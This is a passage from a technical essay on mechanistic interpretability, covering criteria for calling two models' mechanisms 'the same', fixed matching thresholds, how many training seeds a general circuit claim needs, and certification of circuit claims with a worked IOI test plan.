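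Glukhov accepts comparisons between models but wants researchers to state which differences they ignore and whether they are comparing behaviour, structure or process. Structural claims need what he calls a gauge fix, a convention for choosing one representative among equivalent sets of weights. He also expects several levels of identity, so a compressed model may count as the same as the original under a behavioural rule but different under a structural one. These distinctions have legal consequences because the EU AI Act requires "identification and traceability" of AI systems.

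His demand for explicit criteria is well supported, but symmetries are a weak reason to call identity a convention, because researchers can write out many of them exactly and ignore the differences they create. Non-unique explanations are a stronger reason. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which presents a method for splitting a model's weights into components, raises the possibility that one model has many equally faithful decompositions. If so, researchers have to choose a decomposition before they can compare two models, and the models don't determine that choice.

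Even then, only the choice of rule is a convention. Once we fix the rule, whether two models satisfy it is a matter of fact, and our purpose limits which rules are useful. A developer can't make a monitor work on a new model by loosening the definition of "the same model".

### Fixed thresholds in the Mechanistic Validity project

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E6 (Cross-Architecture Generalization)* applies this kind of explicit rule to claims across model families. A mechanism passes if researchers find it in at least one other family, so testing only GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which belong to the same family, is not enough. Researchers must report the matching rule, the score and the score expected by chance. Acceptable rules include a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the directions that heads write, a classifier that identifies corresponding components, and successful transfer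 of interchange interventions.

These rules test different things, so one finding could pass the intervention test and fail the cosine test. The criterion's 0.7 threshold is unexplained, and a fixed cosine threshold is hard to justify because two models can run the same mechanism in rotated coordinates, which would make the raw cosine close to zero. If their residual streams have different widths, as in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2B, the cosine isn't defined until we fit a map between them, and a more flexible map will usually give a higher score. The required chance baseline could correct for this if researchers calculate it with the same kind of map.

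Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer* has similar problems. It matches heads by role and relative depth, then calculates the share of the larger model's circuit that has a counterpart in the smaller one. A share above 70% counts as "genuine algorithmic structure", 40% to 70% as a shared core, and below 30% as a likely artefact of model size. Suppose a small model's circuit has 20 heads, all with counterparts in a larger model's circuit of 80. The share is 25%, so the result would count as a likely artefact even though all the small model's heads transferred.

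The 70% threshold is also not calibrated against extraction noise. Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap circuits have an average Jaccard index of 0.561, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. A model compared with itself could therefore only just pass. Edges are less stable than heads, so the figure may be too pessimistic for this rule, but it shows why the threshold should depend on the extraction method.

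Mechanistic Validity also proposes a relative standard, which is more useful. Results from two methods applied to the same circuit should agree more than results from one method applied to different circuits. Li and Subramani's component circuits fail this test.

The project has begun investigating Gemma-2B and Qwen-0.5B but has not completed causal tests across models, so it doesn't claim to have met its own criterion. It rates its finding only as "Proposed", the status for claims that still lack evidence from such tests.

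### How many seeds a general claim needs

Suppose a mechanism appears in a fraction $p$ of the models that a training recipe can produce. The chance that $n$ independently sampled seeds all show it is $p^n$. If they all do, the one-sided 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance equals 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Seeds tested, all with the mechanism | Lower bound on its frequency |
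|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.72 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.94 |

Even if all five tested seeds show a mechanism, nearly half of all seeds could lack it. If eight of nine tested seeds show the mechanism rather than all nine, the lower confidence bound on the share of seeds that have it falls from 0.72 to 0.57.

$n$ is the number of independently trained models, not the number of prompts or pairs of models. Extracting a circuit repeatedly from the same model doesn't increase $n$. Anani and colleagues ran their certification procedure with 40 seeds on each of 100 image classes, and even for the ten least stable classes, any two circuits for the same class overlapped by more than 95%. But the seeds changed only which examples the procedure deleted, so the result provides no evidence about retrained models.

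Released models are not a random sample of seeds, because developers reuse one another's architectures and data, fine-tune several models from the same base, and may release only the run that worked best. Five released models with the same mechanism can therefore provide less evidence than five independent runs. It is also unclear what population the bound would describe, which is Trott's objection to general claims about language models.

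The five retrained GPT-2 models that He and colleagues studied come closer, but they can support only a claim about their shared training recipe, not about transformers in general. The bound also assumes that researchers chose the mechanism before looking at the sample. If they instead found it by searching the five models for something in common, its presence in all five would be much weaker evidence.

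### What certification establishes

He and colleagues developed a theory of how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about one model. In their theory, a certificate is a rule for when to stop an experiment and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it under this rule is at most $\alpha$, however long the experiment runs.

Let $\theta$ be the model's actual mechanism and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of mechanisms for which the claim is false. Each type of intervention $a$ produces results with a distribution $P^a_\theta$, and an experiment spends a share $w_a$ of its trials on it. The information distance is

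$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \inf_{\theta' \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how much evidence an average trial provides for $\theta$ over $\theta'$. $D^*$ is therefore the average evidence per trial against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, under the best mix of interventions. Any certificate that is sure to eventually assert a true claim needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data is enough.

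For a claim that some small set of heads switches the answer with a probability above $\tau$, the distance depends on the best set's success rate $\mu$:

$$D^* = \mu \ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

In the GPT-2 model from seed 21, the best pair of heads has a success rate of 0.963. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $D^*$ is about 0.028, so certification needs at least 106 interventions on average. The original GPT-2 small needs three heads, and their success rate of 0.905 raises that minimum to about 19,000. He and colleagues' certificates took a median of 528 interventions for the seed-21 model and 93,916 for the original, partly because the procedure also had to find the successful set among many candidates. Close to the threshold, halving the gap between the success rate and $\tau$ roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

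Researchers usually estimate success rates on a fixed batch of prompts and check whether any exceeds the threshold. Claims that were false by half a percentage point passed this check 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and still passed 16% of the time with 2,000. Trying many sets and reporting the best one makes such errors more likely.

He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families. The tasks were IOI, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. Before running the final tests, they registered claims that at most $k$ heads were sufficient at a given threshold, along with the number of interventions they expected to need.

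The audit certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the registered range for 89% of the certified claims. All three failures came from the smallest model at a threshold of 0.98. Its most-tested sets had success rates between 0.9804 and 0.9810, too close to the threshold to certify within the budget of 200,000 interventions.

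This is strong evidence that the method works and that the resources it needs are predictable. But He and colleagues registered only claims that had already passed in the pilot, so the result doesn't mean that 99% of published circuit claims would pass an audit. Each certificate also covers only one model and the kind of prompts tested.

### Why separate certificates don't certify sameness

The claim that "some set of at most two heads is sufficient" can be true of two models for different reasons. The heads in one model might pass on the position of the repeated name, while those in the other pass on the name itself.

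The audits of refusal have the same limitation. In each of the five models that refused most harmful requests, He and colleagues needed only 120 to 200 interventions to certify that, for more than 90% of these requests, removing some direction stops the model from refusing. But they chose candidate directions separately in each model, so the certificates don't show that the directions correspond or that the models use them in the same way.

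To certify sameness, researchers need a claim that relates the two models. They can't use a claim that two success rates are exactly equal, because an arbitrarily small change to either rate would make it false, so $D^*$ is zero. They could instead certify that the rates differ by less than 0.05, but this would show only that the rates are similar. They would also need claims about what the heads carry and where they send it.

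It is easier to certify that two models differ than that they are the same. Qwen2.5's 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads to recall capitals at a threshold of 0.9, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models need exactly three. Each count depends on an upper and a lower bound, and the error probabilities of these bounds add up. The 1.5-billion-parameter model therefore has a smaller circuit than the other two, although all three could still use the same algorithm.

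### One claim about two IOI models

Suppose we want to predict how two of the retrained GPT-2 models, seeds 21 and 81, will handle new IOI sentences. We claim they use the same algorithm, in which a head in layer 8 carries the position of the repeated name and a head in layer 10 copies the other name to the output. The claim could fail at several steps.

1. We check that both models can do the task. They are correct on 99.2% and 99.7% of 4,096 prompts. These prompts come from only 12 templates, so the models could still differ on other sentences.

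2. We write down the criterion. The level is the algorithm, with the position of the repeated name as its intermediate variable. Heads may have different numbers, and a linear map may relate what they write. As the tolerance, we could require position information alone to produce at least half the effect of patching both heads. Random heads from the same layers provide the baseline. As a known non-match, we could build a transformer that passes on the repeated name instead of its position. If our test doesn't reject that model, we need a better test.

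3. We find the heads. In seed 21, heads 8.4 and 10.10 together switch the answer in 96.3% of tests. In seed 81, heads 8.7 and 10.5 do so in 97.5%. Certifying that two heads are sufficient at a threshold of 0.9 takes a median of 528 interventions in one model and 391 in the other. With $\alpha = 0.05$ for each, the chance of at least one false certificate is at most 10%.

4. We test what the layer-8 heads carry. In step 3, the donor prompt repeated a different name, which changed the name, its position and the correct answer all at once. The success rates therefore can't show which of these the heads pass on.

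For step 4, we need a donor prompt that changes only the position. The base prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the donor swaps the first two names. John is the repeated name in both and Mary is the correct answer, but the first "John" moves from second place to first. We patch only the layer-8 head and let the later layers recompute.

| What the layer-8 head carries | Expected effect on the base prompt |
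|---|---|
| Position of the repeated name | The answer shifts towards John |
| The repeated name itself | The answer stays with Mary |

If the head carries the position, "first place" now marks Mary as the repeated name, so the answer should be John. No single head switches the answer in more than 48% of the original tests in either model, so we should measure the change in the logit difference instead of counting switched answers. If the logit difference shifts toward John in only one model, our claim is false. If it shifts in neither, the models may still share an algorithm, but not the one we proposed.

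5. We test the layer-10 heads by checking whether they copy names to the output. We also ablate them together with possible backup heads. If one of them affects the answer without copying names, the claim fails even if the layer-8 heads match.

6. We move an intervention between the models. We fit a linear map from the output of head 8.4 in seed 21 to that of head 8.7 in seed 81, using unrelated text, and patch the mapped output into seed 81. The effect should be close to that of seed 81's own donor output and larger than with a map from an untrained model. Failure here would rule out reusing a monitor through this map. It would not rule out a shared algorithm, because the two heads could encode position in ways that no linear map relates.

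7. We test a new prediction. If both models rely on detecting the repeated name, they should make more errors when a sentence repeats both names, as GPT-2 small does. If only one model's error rate rises, we can't use the proposed algorithm to predict how both will behave.

The results from He and colleagues cover steps 1 and 3. They support the claim that both models can do the task and that two heads at similar depths carry the answer in each, but whether the models share an algorithm has not been tested. Even if the claim passed every step, two successful seeds would give a lower bound of only 0.22 on how often this training recipe produces the algorithm.
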